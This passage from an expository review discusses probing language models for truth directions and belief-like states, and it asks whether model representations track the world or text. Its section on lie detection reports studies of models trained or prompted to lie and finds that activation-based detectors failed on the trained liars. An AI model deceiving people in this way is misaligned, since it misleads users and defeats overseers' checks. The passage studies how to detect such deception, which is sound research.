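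Marks and Tegmark therefore trained some of their probes on both plain and negated sentences. They also checked that truth was distinct from how likely the text was. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 across their plain sentences about cities, but −0.63 across the negated ones. In the middle-sized model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated true from false in opposite directions, while in the largest model they shared a direction. They could also edit the activations to make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The direction from the average false statement to the average true one worked best for this.

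Later studies have supported much of this reply. *Truth is Universal* uses one direction that separates true from false in both plain and negated sentences, and another that flips with negation. Its classifier was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that probes failed with negation, but only in some layers. Probes trained on plain facts classified such facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, but got negated facts backwards between the fourth and tenth layers. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, which would fit the difference Marks and Tegmark saw between model sizes.

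*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows, in a very small model, one way that training on text can produce a truth direction. In the training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then slowly learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. This leaves some doubt about the state's content. The state was useful because it indicated what kind of text the model was reading, so "this text is reliable" may describe its function just as well as "this is true" does.

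### Personas and hidden beliefs

Ordinary text rarely separates what is true from what the speaker takes to be true, but role-play does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. They tested whether eight existing probes labelled the falsehoods as false or, in line with the character's beliefs, as true. Many failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given under the same character's instructions. A probe that passes an easier test may therefore be detecting the instructions themselves.

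Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied a different kind of mismatch, using thirteen models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney checked the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. Across 31 models prompted to lie, four detectors did better on the more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the thirteen trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning stayed fairly accurate, at 82 per cent, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning.

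These failures show that a probe can work on many topics, and even on sentences containing "not", while detecting something that usually, but not always, accompanies truth. The models may still have a truth direction that a better probe might find.

### Standards for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the two philosophers who found the problem with negation propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

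- *Accuracy:* the state should be right about most things that the model is in a position to know.
- *Coherence:* it should treat a statement and its negation as opposites, give the same verdict when someone rephrases a statement, and extend to combinations with "and" and "or".
- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading it should work across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use:* the model should rely on it, in the way that beliefs guide action, when it works out what to write.

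A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because researchers can test it only on settled, uncontroversial statements. On those, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online", so a probe for either gets the same score. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because many properties other than truth obey the laws of probability. For any statement x and any further property P, such as being commonly believed,

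Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe that reads "true and commonly believed" can therefore be perfectly coherent.

Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for parts of speech. Editing the representation of a noun from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". But a false belief can have almost any effect, depending on the model's goal, and an accurate belief would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest cases where the effect is easier to predict. If a researcher edits the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and someone asks what to take out in the rain, the model might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

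By these standards, the truth directions do well on accuracy for simple statements. Their coherence is better in the middle layers and in larger models, at least for negation. The evidence for uniformity is weaker, because the direction can change with the type of sentence. The evidence for use comes mainly from asking a model whether a statement is true and then editing the state. This shows that the model can use the state to judge truth, but not that it does so in other tasks, such as answering a question about umbrellas. The evidence therefore gives fair support to the claim that some models have a belief-like state about simple facts, but much weaker support to the claim that we can read off what a model believes on any subject.

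Herrmann and Levinstein don't add the possibility of error as a standard, since a state that represents truth can always mark a false statement as true. They also acknowledge that uniformity is partly for our convenience. A model could represent truth differently for each topic, and it would then have beliefs of a sort, but no single state for a probe to find.

### Text or the world

A truth direction seems to be about the world, but a model trained only on text has never encountered anything except text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) compared such a model to a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller argue that it can't know what "coconut" means.

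One reply is that a model's states can match the structure of the world anyway. For example, models' activations for colour words have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves, and linear probes can recover the locations of places and the dates of events. Williams warns that such a match might be a side effect of matching the text. If people write about navy and turquoise in ways that reflect how the colours look, a model that matches the text will also match the colours. On a theory like Shea's, what the states represent depends on which match the model exploits.

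The model must first be sensitive to the relations among its states. Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024), who took the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding it is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

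To learn whether the relations are about countries or about words, Williams suggests strengthening the states' match to each separately and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. This requires cases where the two differ. For instance, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra". If the model exploits the real relation between countries and capitals, moving its states closer to that relation should improve performance more than moving them closer to patterns of word use. For a model with only pre-training, better performance means better predictions of text. Even such a model could exploit facts about geography, as a step towards predicting what a badly informed person would write.

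Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this in *More than Correlation*. They pushed a model's states for cities away from the true coordinates, and the model got much worse at naming the country. Williams points out that they didn't test the rival possibility that the states match patterns in text. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict words. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models use something map-like, but it doesn't yet show that the map represents the Earth rather than how people write about it.

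Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the network a little further to report the force on a planet. If it had already been using Newton's law to predict the orbits, it should have learned this easily and applied it to new cases. Instead its forces were poor. When a program searched for a simple formula to fit them, it found nothing like Newton's law, and it found different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

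This is good evidence that the network's skill didn't come from a general law of force, but weaker evidence that the network represented nothing about the solar systems. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network could predict the next position from the shape of an orbit without calculating any force. Further training may also fail to bring out information that the network holds in an awkward form. Still, the result fits a theory based on function. Training rewarded the network only for correct positions, so it favored representing force only if that helped the network predict them. The force depends on the masses and positions of the bodies, so a probe might well decode it from the network's states even if the network had never used it.
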